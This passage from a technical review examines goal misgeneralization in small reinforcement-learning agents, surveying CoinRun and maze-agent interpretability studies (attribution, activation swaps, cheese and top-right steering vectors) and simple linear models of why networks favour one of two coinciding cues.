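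Even if the coin direction does lose its attribution when the coin is in a strange place, there are two possible reasons, and Hilton expected a mixture of them. The layers below might activate the direction less, which would mean that the network partly fails to detect a misplaced coin. Or the layers above might make less use of the same activation, which would mean that the network detects the coin but the coin has little effect on its output. An attribution is an activation multiplied by an average gradient, so a tenfold drop in either reduces it by the same amount. Measuring how strongly the direction responds to coins on both kinds of level would help to separate the two explanations, but the later experiments compare only the network's inputs with its outputs, so they leave the question open.

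Hilton's remaining objection was that the group had labeled each feature by the patches where it responded most strongly. A feature that puts only a small weight on coins may still have coins in most of those patches. He gave the example of the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature from his own study at OpenAI, which had buzzsaws in all its example patches but in play often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw near them. The features that seemed to mix coins with buzzsaws may therefore have had less to do with coins than they appeared to. The same doubt applies to the original coin feature, whose label also came from its strongest responses.

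The value curve from the single episode does not depend on directions or labels, so the mismatch of game versions is the only one of these objections that applies to it. It is also the part of the 2021 analysis that the later work extended.

### Pictures with and without a coin

For the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic responds to by comparing its value estimates on 950 images. These came from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Having a coin in view made no significant difference at any stage, based on 95% confidence intervals.

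This is better evidence than the attributions because it directly measures how the estimate differs when a coin is present. The coin could still have an effect, though. If it raises the estimate in some frames and lowers it in others, the changes could cancel out in the average. A small effect may also be hidden by differences in monsters and obstacles between frames. When OpenAI's agent mistook a background shape for a coin, its estimate rose by only 3 points.

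Nor does the result refute Hilton and colleagues, who studied a different agent. Theirs had a simpler network and ten times as much training, and its critic may have responded to coins more than this one did. (The false coin appeared next to a wall, so even that response may have depended on context.)

The end of a level differs from the middle in more than its wall, so Langosco and colleagues also made saliency maps. These show the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel of the frame,

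sᵢ = ∂V/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Unlike the integrated gradients of the OpenAI study, this measures only how the estimate would respond to a very small change in the frame as it is. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes enemies and buzzsaws too.

Langosco and colleagues say the coin might still be somewhat important to the critic, judging by the maps alone. Comparing images showed no such importance. The two findings are compatible because a coin changes many pixels at once and by a large amount. Suppose brightening one part of the coin raises the estimate by 0.3 and brightening another part lowers it by 0.3. Both parts would stand out on the map, but their effects would cancel, so the coin as a whole would contribute nothing to the estimate.

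There are two further reasons not to read much into how bright an object looks. Langosco and colleagues divided each map by its own largest value, so the maps can be used to compare places within one frame, but not how much the coin matters in different frames. They also disregarded the signs, which were often as puzzling as in the OpenAI study, so a highlighted wall could either raise or lower the value estimate. The high estimate at the end of the level suggests that the wall raises it.

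### A wall the agent can run through

Shah and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent's goal as reaching the end of the level. Koch and colleagues describe the proxy both this way and as "move right". In ordinary play, the two descriptions fit the same behavior, since an agent that only moves right ends up against the end wall and stays there.

To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should stop when it got there, or come back after overshooting. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so its true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 2.6%.

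The critic's output did not match this behaviour. In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. The agent kept moving after the peak. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

The evidence is stronger for the actor than for the critic. Beyond the wall, the agent sees frames unlike any in its training, so a low value estimate there may reflect unfamiliar scenery as much as distance from the wall. But the actor first had to leave the near side of the wall, where its surroundings resembled those it knew, and it did so every time. Its actions beyond the wall are harder to interpret, because it could be pressing "right" to pursue something in that direction or only because that is its most common action.

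### How the actor and critic came to differ

It may seem strange that an actor should disagree with the critic that trained it. PPO scores each action by its advantage, a weighted sum of the surprises that follow the action. A surprise is the amount by which things turned out better than the critic had estimated:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here r and γ are still the reward and the discount factor, and λ controls how quickly later surprises lose weight. Langosco and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which halves the weight about every 13 steps. If the coin is 60 steps away, its reward has a weight of only about 4% in the sum. So through most of a level, the actor learns mainly from changes in the critic's estimate.

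The actor learns only which actions raise the value estimate. On ordinary levels, the estimate rises as the agent moves right, toward the wall. The actor doesn't learn to stop at the wall, because on these levels it reaches the coin there and the episode ends. Langosco and colleagues call what it learns a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because going right is a proxy for reaching the wall, which is itself a proxy for reaching the coin.

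The critic and the actor also have different jobs. For an agent that is certain to finish and is n steps from the coin, the correct value estimate is 10 × 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.42 at 60 steps and 9.95 at 5 steps. To get both right, the critic needs information about how far the agent has come, and the sight of the end wall is a reliable source of it. The actor only has to pick the better action. Ending up one step nearer to the coin instead of one step further away adds 0.019 to the value at 60 steps and 0.020 at 5 steps, so the same rule works at both distances and the actor can do without the wall. In real levels the agent can also die, which widens the difference in value because an agent near the end has fewer monsters left to pass. This makes the wall even more useful to the critic, while the actor can get by with dodging whatever is in front of the agent.

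A feature in the layers that the actor and critic share can change the value estimate without changing the agent's actions. The actor converts its action scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose that the last shared layer contains a wall detector with activation h, that the critic computes V = 5 + 4h, and that the actor has two actions, with a score of 3 + h for right and h for left. When the wall appears and h goes from 0 to 1, the value estimate rises from 5 to 9, but the probability of going right stays at 95% because both scores rise by the same amount.

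The critic alone is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. Someone who studied the critic of OpenAI's agent on ordinary levels would have expected the agent to seek coins, while someone who used the 950 images to study the later agent's critic would have expected that agent to seek the wall. The second prediction is much closer, and would have seemed correct on any level with a solid wall, but it still gets the actor's proxy wrong. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could go wrong in this way even if the critic had learned the true value function. So even a critic that responds to coins exactly as the designers hoped would not guarantee that the agent will collect them.

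An analyst worried about a proxy would do better to examine the actor's scores, such as the difference between its scores for moving right and moving left. The comparison with and without a coin works for this difference as well as for the value estimate, and needs only recorded frames with the coin painted out. A large change would show that the actor responds to coins. No change would be less conclusive, since an agent that seeks coins may have learned where they always are and not need to see them.

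### The missing circuit in the actor

None of these experiments shows how the actor produces the agent's run to the right. The image comparison and the permeable wall vary the network's input and record its output, and the saliency maps relate pixels to the critic's output. Langosco and colleagues established only which description fits the actor's behaviour. They did not locate a circuit in the actor, meaning a set of features and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour.

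To find the circuit, researchers would have to intervene inside the network. They could record the activations on one frame where the agent runs right and another where it does something else, copy activations from one case into the other, one connection at a time, and see which substitutions change the action. Researchers have traced circuits this way in language models much larger than the CoinRun agent, so size should not be an obstacle. They could then repeat the search on versions of the agent saved during training to see when it first starts running right, or retrain the agent to go after the coin and see which connections change.

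The actor could run right because "right" has a high score by default, with features for monsters and pits lowering it when necessary. No feature would then represent the proxy goal, and a search for features that respond to something on the screen would miss it. Integrated gradients would miss it too, because they exclude the network's output when the whole layer is set to zero, which is where a default preference would appear. Reading the actor's scores with the layer at zero would be a quick check that requires no shifted levels. A strong preference for "right" would be a warning, though only a rough one, since the layer's activations are unlikely ever to all be zero during play.

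## Finding the source of corner-seeking in a maze agent

The CoinRun agent ran right almost wherever the coin was, so researchers could not compare this behaviour with another from the same agent. They can do so with one of the maze agents, which Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of each maze. When the cheese is outside that region, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

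Both behaviours come from the same weights, so researchers can take two nearly identical inputs that lead to different choices and look for the activations that differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, by contrast, had to compare separate agents to study a preference for colour or shape.

### When the agent chooses the cheese

The agent seeks cheese as well as the corner because of the size of the region where the cheese was placed during training. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, with the cheese in the top right n × n squares for n from 1 to 15. When n was 1, walking to the corner always earned the reward. Alexander Turner, who supervised the main study of these networks, reports in *Maze-solving agents* (2023) that the cheese has no effect on that network's decisions. When n was 5, the cheese could be several squares from the corner, so walking to the corner did not always earn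 the reward and the agent had to learn to find the cheese.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the n = 5 network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. If the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, they do so at a single "decision square". The team sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so this is a fairly mild case of goal misgeneralization.

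Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. The agent goes for the cheese mainly when it is near the corner, where it was during training.

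Mini and colleagues also argue that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close, even if the walk is long. If the agent only maximized discounted reward, its behavior would depend on the number of steps instead. The evidence for an effect of visual distance is weaker, partly because visual distance and walking distance from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. Also, among the 13 networks the team compared, the coefficient for visual distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

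### The cheese-tracking channels

The network has 15 convolutional layers, followed by fully connected ones. After the eighth convolutional layer, the network's activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the screen. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In eleven channels, including their main example, channel 55, a patch of high activation moved with the cheese.

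To test whether these channels affect behaviour through the position of the cheese, the team swapped activations between runs. They ran the network on a second maze m′, recorded the eleven channels, and put the recorded values into a run on the original maze m:

A_C(m) ← A_C(m′)

Here C is the set of eleven channels. The other 117 channels kept their values from m, and the later layers ran as usual. If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, giving them values from a second maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. If the second maze has its cheese elsewhere, the agent should act as though the cheese in its own maze had moved.

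Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference is good causal evidence that the channels influence the choice by tracking the cheese, but the 11% means that they also carry other information.

In a second measurement, which gave less favorable results, the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and added a control with eleven other channels chosen at random.

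| Channels swapped | Same cheese position | Random cheese position |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the cheese position added to the effect only in the cheese-tracking channels, and about 70% of their effect remained when the position stayed the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on position is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only position. However, averaging over all squares dilutes the result, since most squares in a corridor offer only one sensible way forward.

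The team then wrote a false cheese into the network. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, where real cheese normally produces about 0.6, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t actions on the direct path to the target:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all targets, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. P is a per-step score, so at 0.695 the agent has a less than 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move, though it can recover from one. Real cheese at the target attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

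The agent was harder to steer towards targets far from the route to the top right. When the team swapped in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right. So the channels carry the position of the cheese, and something later in the network determines whether the agent goes there. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but that name is too strong, because an agent trained to avoid cheese would also need to track it.

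### Removing the cheese and adding the corner

The team also edited the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at its starting square, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v = A(maze with cheese) − A(maze without cheese)

They then subtracted this "cheese vector" v at every step of a run with the cheese present. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. At other squares, the agent's new position changes the activations, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to work, but it did. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

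Adding v did not make the agent seek cheese more. The vector also worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. Both results suggest that v marks cheese at one place on the screen. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it would only mark cheese that the network had already detected. If v had represented a general appetite for cheese, adding it should have increased the attraction, wherever the cheese was.

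When the team subtracted the cheese vector, the agent went towards the corner. They had added nothing to send it there, so its tendency to go to the corner did not depend on detecting cheese.

Turner looked for a vector for the corner as well. His colleague Peli Grietzer had noticed that the corner attracted the agent more when an open path led all the way to it. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the activations of the original maze from those of the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner, even in mazes where it had previously stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in others. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects together. (The team had asked readers to predict its findings in a post that opens the series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023).)

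But subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, which Turner could not explain. Perhaps the vector represents an open path at the top right, since that was the only difference between the two mazes. Subtraction would then have little to remove in a maze without such a path. Another of Turner's results fits this reading. When he took a vector from a tiny maze and added it in a larger one, the agent walked to the centre. Tiny mazes sit in the middle of the screen, surrounded by padding, so the tiny maze's top right corner was roughly at the larger maze's centre. A vector that strengthened a general preference for the top right should not have had this effect. Turner showed these cases as pictures of single mazes, though, so the explanation remains a guess.

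### Mazes that differ by one wall

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a capstone project from the ARENA training programme, studies the same network from the output end. The researcher examined the last convolutional layer, just before the fully connected layers that lead to the actions.

1. Build two mazes that are identical except for the position of one wall. In one the agent must go up to reach the cheese, and in the other it must go right.
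2. Run the network on both and compare the activations. Parts that barely change cannot carry the distinction between the two routes. To judge whether a change is large, one can compare it with how much the same activation varies over random mazes.
3. Check the best candidates on rotated copies of the two mazes, and then on random ones.

Channel 121 stood out among the two mazes and their rotations because its activations summed to more than 35 in the two cases where the path to the cheese led up, and to at most 10.4 in the other six. In ordinary mazes, a high sum almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up.

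The researcher then collected 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 shifted mazes in which the agent stood at a decision square and the sum exceeded 30. The table gives the percentage of mazes in each category.

| Mazes | Cheese is up, agent goes up | Cheese is up, agent goes elsewhere | Corner is up, agent goes up | Corner is up, agent goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
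| Shifted | 34.7 | 4.4 | 60.4 | 0.5 |

In the shifted mazes, the agent still went up 95% of the time, but going up now usually led to the corner. The channel was still connected with moving up, but much less with the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moving right. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the decision square tends to be closer to both destinations in ordinary mazes, and the researcher did not control for this.

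To find out whether channel 121 causes the agent to go up, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. The edit gained it the cheese in 15.7% of mazes and lost it the cheese in 3.5%. (The four reported outcomes add up to only 98%, so a few mazes are unaccounted for.)

This is causal evidence that the channel pushes the agent up, but it does not show that the channel is a source of corner-seeking. When the cheese is at the bottom right, going up is usually a mistake, so weakening any upward push should help. Mazes with the cheese at the top left would distinguish a channel that drives only corner-seeking from a plain signal for "up". Zeroing the channel in those mazes should still help the agent find the cheese in the first case, but should often do harm in the second.

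Swapping the channel's activations between the two paired mazes, as Mini and colleagues did with theirs, would also be a cleaner test than zeroing. Zero is a common value for channel 121, but some important channels in that layer never take values close to zero. The agent's choice also doesn't depend on just a few channels. When the researcher zeroed the 16 that seemed most important for the original pair, the action probabilities changed a great deal, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese.

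The two studies together narrow down where the network chooses a direction. After eight convolutional layers, it has channels that mark the cheese's location. After fifteen, it has channels that mark which way to go, and these are active only around the agent's position. Between those layers, the network converts locations into a direction, which by the fifteenth layer often leads to the corner. The fully connected layers then combine the remaining pushes. The capstone project proposes that the agent goes in whichever direction the combined push is stronger, but this does not explain why channels like 121 become active on the way to the corner.

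### Saliency maps and feature maps

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same maze network with other tools. They first looked at feature maps, which are pictures of each channel's activations. In the first layer, they saw channels for the maze's walls, paths and corners, but none for the cheese. When they instead grouped positions by their values across all 64 channels, they could identify positions that belonged to the cheese. Evidently, looking at one channel at a time can miss something that a combination of channels represents.

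They again found no map for the cheese in a layer of the second block, and suggested that goal misgeneralization might be the reason, since the network may have learned to ignore the cheese. The eleven channels that Mini and colleagues found slightly deeper in the network are evidence against this. Grouping did not help much at that depth either. At the layer with channel 55, one method put most positions in a single class and each of the rest in its own class.

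Trim and Grayston got their more useful results by editing the maze and reading the action probabilities. In a maze without cheese, the agent went up with over 80% probability. That could have been a habit of going up, so they built a maze in which the way to the corner first led left. The agent went left with 96% probability. In another maze, with cheese at the bottom left, it went right with 69% probability. The saliency map for that decision highlighted a broad area at the top right and only faintly highlighted the cheese.

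In another maze, the map was bright around the cheese, but the agent moved away from it. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the agent was going to the corner first in order to reach the cheese from there. When they placed the agent in the corner, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This result does not support the idea, but one maze cannot rule it out.

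These edits give causal evidence about how the maze affects the agent's actions, though each point rests on only one or two mazes. Trim and Grayston never changed an activation inside the network, so their maps can only suggest where to intervene. The causal evidence about the network's internals comes from the swaps, the added and subtracted vectors, and the zeroing of channel 121, and most of it concerns the cheese.

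### A corner feature or a default

The agent's network might have a separate feature that marks the corner as a destination. If so, removing that feature should stop the agent from going to the corner while leaving it able to find cheese. Or the weights might make the agent head to the corner by default, unless a strong enough cheese signal overrides this.

The evidence suggests that going to the corner is the agent's default behavior. The agent goes there when there is no cheese and when researchers have subtracted the cheese vector, and subtracting the top-right vector does not stop it. None of these studies found an edit that removed the attraction to the corner but kept the attraction to cheese. These two negative results are weak support, because the researchers searched mainly for representations of cheese and directions, and Turner's top-right vector may have been the wrong one to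 subtract.

Any such default must also be more complex than the one suggested for CoinRun, where a high score for "right" might be enough. The maze agent turns left when the path to the corner leads left, so it has to work out a route from the walls. This computation must be reflected in the activations, though it may be spread over many channels and positions.

The capstone project includes a "wild guess" about where the default came from. The agent may have learned to go to the corner first and to look for the cheese later. Once it found the cheese every time, training may have stopped improving it before the old habit was gone. Researchers could test this with versions of the network saved during training. If the guess is right, early versions should already go to the corner while the cheese-tracking channels still have little effect on their actions.

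If the corner has its own feature, paired mazes are a promising way to find it. Researchers could choose pairs in which a small change makes the agent switch from cheese to corner, then swap activations between the two mazes one layer at a time, from the eighth layer to the fifteenth. The first layer where a swap changes the agent's choice would be the place to look for the feature. But this requires examples of the agent choosing the corner over the cheese, which come from shifted mazes.

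If corner-seeking is the agent's default, an analyst would not find a separate component to remove and would have to remove whatever competes with the default. Painting out the cheese in ordinary mazes would do that, but the result would be as ambiguous as with the coin, because a good cheese-seeker would also head for the usual place. Clearer evidence is that the agent passes up cheese it has detected. To try to produce this behavior without a shifted maze, an analyst could move the cheese within the training region, find the channels that follow it, and write a false cheese into those channels far from the corner. If the agent ignored the false cheese, that would be a warning, although real cheese attracts this agent more strongly, and moving the real cheese to the same spot would be a simpler test.

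## Separating the intended goal from a proxy that always coincides with it

The maze agent sometimes chose the cheese and sometimes the corner, so researchers could compare the two behaviours. Ordinary CoinRun levels don't allow this comparison. Suppose that one agent seeks the coin and another seeks the end wall, and that both play only levels where the coin lies next to the wall. They see the same frames, take the same actions and earn the same rewards. Recordings of their play would be identical, and their rewards give training no basis for favouring either. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data perfectly and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

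The two agents may still compute their actions differently, like the two critics from the earlier example. Both critics raise the estimate by 2 points at the end of a level, but one adds 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, while the other adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. These contributions depend on the weights, so an analyst might hope to find them by examining the weights before anyone moves a coin.

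### A linear model of two coinciding cues

A model with only two weights shows where such contributions could come from. In every frame where the end of the level is visible, let the coin produce a signal of strength a and the wall a signal of strength b. In all other frames, both signals are zero. The strengths stand for how strongly each object registers in the network before it has learned anything, so a large wall may well be stronger than a small coin. The critic multiplies the signals by weights p and q and adds the results:

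rise in V = pa + qb

The correct rise is 2 points, so any weights with pa + qb = 2 fit the training data perfectly. If a = 1 and b = 3, the options include p = 2 and q = 0, which uses only the coin, and p = 0 and q = 2/3, which uses only the wall.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, settles on one of these solutions. At each step, it changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times the signal that the weight multiplies. The error is the same for both weights, so p grows in proportion to a, and q in proportion to b. If both start at zero, then p = ka and q = kb throughout, and training stops when k(a² + b²) = 2. The contributions are then

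- coin: pa = 2a²/(a² + b²)
- wall: qb = 2b²/(a² + b²)

For a = 1 and b = 3, the coin contributes 0.2 points and the wall 1.8. The wall's signal is three times as strong but contributes nine times as much, because a stronger signal makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight.

The critic that training reaches also depends on the starting weights. Each training step adds the same amount to bp as to aq, so bp − aq never changes. A critic that adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall has p = 3 and q = −1/3, which makes the difference 9⅓. In this model, training could only reach that critic from starting weights with the same difference. Real networks start from random weights, so if two cues are equally strong, the random seed may determine which contributes more.

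The training method also affects how much the coin and the wall each contribute. Adam, a variant of gradient descent common in reinforcement learning, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients. The two weights then grow at the same pace, and the coin contributes 0.5 points instead of 0.2. Adding layers favours the stronger cue, which here is the wall. If each signal passes through two weights in succession, all starting at 0.1, gradient descent enlarges each weight in proportion to its partner, so the wall's lead compounds and the coin contributes only about 0.04 of the 2 points.

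In principle, a few shifted frames, in which the wall appears without the coin, would be enough to separate the two goals. If the correct rise in those frames is zero, only p = 2 and q = 0 fits all the data. But these frames affect the weights in proportion to their share of the training data, so a few may change the weights little, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue for shifted levels.

### When attribution recovers the contributions

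In the linear model, integrated gradients attributes exactly pa to the coin and qb to the wall. One ordinary frame is enough to obtain the 0.2 and the 1.8, which correctly predict what the critic would do if the coin and the wall appeared separately. The critic's internals can therefore reveal how it would respond in that case, which its behaviour cannot do while the two always appear together.

This works only if the chosen layer has separate activations for the coin and the wall and the rest of the network adds up their effects. The table shows three ways to combine a coin activation c and a wall activation w. At the end of an ordinary level, c and w are both 1, and all three combinations raise the estimate by 2 points.

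| Rule | Coin's attribution on an ordinary frame | Wall's attribution on an ordinary frame | Rise for a coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + w (effects add up) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2cw (both are necessary) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2(c + w − cw) (either is enough) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rules produce identical attributions but respond differently to a lone coin. An analyst could tell them apart by setting w to zero on an ordinary frame, since any rise that remains comes from the coin alone.

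Neither attribution nor removal helps if the network has merged the two cues. A later layer may contain a single "end of level" unit that becomes active when the coin and the wall appear together. Attribution at that layer would credit this unit with all 2 points, and the patches where it responded most strongly would show coins next to walls, so a designer looking for a coin feature would mistake it for one. The analyst could use an earlier layer to check how the unit depends on each object, but the network might have no layer with separate features, because training does little to separate objects that always appear together. In that case, the analyst would have to edit the image itself.

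At the other extreme, the network may not represent the coin at all, as Trinh and colleagues suspected of their CoinRun agents. The coin then contributes nothing and there is no coin feature to find, which is hard to distinguish from a failed search.

### Which cue a network prefers

If signal strength before training decides which cue wins, we should be able to predict the winner from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found this pattern in image classifiers. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In one experiment, two features always went together, so that every triangle might be red, and the network could classify the images by either. After training, the researchers fitted probes to the upper layers to measure how accurately each feature could be read.

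One of the two features was always much easier to read than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture, in both standard network designs tested. The order was the same when probes read the features from networks with random weights. Training sometimes made the harder feature even harder to read than it had been at the start, although that feature predicted the label perfectly.

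A network can rely more on a proxy than on the intended feature even when the two don't always coincide. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network two groups of binary inputs. One group contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other contained a hard feature, which required combining inputs non-linearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. The researchers measured reliance on each feature by testing the network on data where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

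Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining untrained networks as an easy way to predict which features a network might use. For CoinRun, one could fit probes for the coin and the end wall to an agent with random weights. The coin and the wall would need to appear independently in the frames, since a probe for the coin could otherwise succeed by detecting the wall. This would not require running an agent on the frames, but someone would have to think of the wall as a possible proxy. The results may not carry over from classifiers to reinforcement learning, where the agent's own behaviour affects what it sees. Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks only before and after training, so their results do not show when a network starts to favour one cue.

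The share of a network's activity that a feature explains is a less reliable guide. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), small networks learned to predict four features at once, so they needed all of them. Adding simple features to the set still reduced how much of the variation in activations the more complex features explained. Part of this reduction may reflect a failure to learn the complex features, because the networks reliably learned the hardest ones only when all the others were simple. Even so, we can't conclude that a network ignores the coin just because its coin feature explains much less of the variation than its wall feature.

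### Tied cues in the colour-and-shape mazes

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their agents to reach a yellow line, which is nearly a pure case of tied cues because, against a black background, it produces equal signals in the red and green channels. The linear model predicts that an agent whose weights start at zero would rely on both channels equally, and that random starting weights would make individual agents rely more on one or the other.

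The agents behaved roughly like this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, varying only the random seed, then offered each a red line and a green line. Similar numbers preferred each line, and many agents had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. Preferences were less balanced with the original textured backgrounds, and the researchers believe this is because the textures are unevenly spread over the colour channels. In the linear model, such a background would make the line stand out more in one channel than in the other.

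The researchers distinguished preference from skill. A trained agent needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so agents that were wandering were easy to recognize. An agent heading for one object also stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

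Even so, the evidence for the colour-channel explanation is behavioural. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred each agent's channel from its choice between the red and green lines, and did not examine the agents' internals. Examining them would be a natural next step, because the first layer of a network has separate weights for each colour channel, so the cues cannot yet have merged there.

Some agents do not fit the explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line, which suggests that it relied on the green channel, but it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. Yellow contains green and red does not, so an agent that relied on green alone should have chosen the gem. The researchers suggest that this agent may have learned the line's shape as well. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Exactly one strongly preferred a white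 gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A rule about which cue agents usually follow could therefore fail for the agent someone plans to use, even if it holds for nearly all the others.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict an agent's preferences without looking at its activations or weights. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a maze agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

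The model describes an object by a vector φ with an entry for each of four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. The vector w contains the agent's ten numbers, and the matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly they learn to value each feature and how much learning about one feature spills over to another. The value of an object is

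v = φ·Sw

and the probability that the agent goes for it, when the alternative is to reach nothing, is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). To simulate training on a goal object, the model adjusts w by gradient ascent to make reaching that object more likely. An additional term, with strength τ, keeps the probability from approaching certainty, so the value of the goal settles at 1/τ. If training runs until then, the result is

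w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where w₀ contains the numbers from before training. In a second stage of training with a different goal, the result of the first stage serves as w₀.

This is a more general version of the linear model. If w₀ is zero, S has no spillover, and the strengths are a for red and b for crosses, then training on a red cross assigns a²/(a² + b²) of the object's value to red and b²/(a² + b²) to the cross shape. However, Brown and Young estimated the strengths from how real agents behaved.

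In their estimates, crosses had the highest squared strength, at 8.9, followed by rings and plusses at 6.1. Blue and red had 4.8 and 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Black is also the colour of the maze walls, which may be why it was such a poor cue. With the estimated spillover included and w₀ set to zero, an agent trained on red crosses should owe about 67% of the goal's value to its shape, but an agent trained on red diamonds only about 44%. The real agents differed in the same way. The one trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. (These agents were among those used to estimate the strengths, so this is an illustration and not an independent test.)

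For the full comparison, Brown and Young added agents trained with unrewarded distractor objects in the maze, bringing the total to 298, and tested them on the same 276 pairs of objects. The table gives the average gap between predicted and observed choices, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 |
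| Only the last stage of training counts | 0.204 |
| No spillover between features | 0.177 |
| All stages count, but not their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Values fitted directly to each agent's choices, adding up over features | 0.125 |

The full model covered most of the distance between guessing and the best possible result for a model that adds up feature values. It was almost as accurate for training histories left out of the fitting, with a gap of 0.153. It also correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs. That figure overstates how well it predicts the choice between the two objects, because it falls to 79.0% when episodes where the agent reached neither object are excluded.

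Agents continued to value the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Under the model, this happens because red already supplied much of the value required in the second stage, leaving less for the cross shape to acquire. An agent that first learned to collect coins in varied places might similarly be slower to learn the wall as a proxy. But the table shows that the order of training mattered little overall, so it would be unwise to rely on this.

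The method still requires tests on shifted levels, but of other agents. Brown and Young did not have to inspect the agent whose preferences they wanted to predict, but they needed many similar agents and had to test them with unfamiliar pairs of objects. This could still be worthwhile if testing the target agent is dangerous and testing small, similar agents is not.

Brown and Young also trained only one agent per training history, so the model cannot predict differences caused by the random seed. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the seed determined which object an agent preferred. Its effect may have been smaller in Brown and Young's experiments, because the red, green and blue objects each used a single colour channel, so the agents had no choice of which channel to use.

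### Training on more than one interpretation of the reward

ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Armstrong and colleagues, tries to correct the CoinRun agent by forming several hypotheses about what it was rewarded for. In the linear model, "only the coin counts" and "only the wall counts" fit the ordinary levels equally well, but they assign different rewards to a frame with a wall and no coin. Such a frame helps separate the hypotheses even without a reward label.

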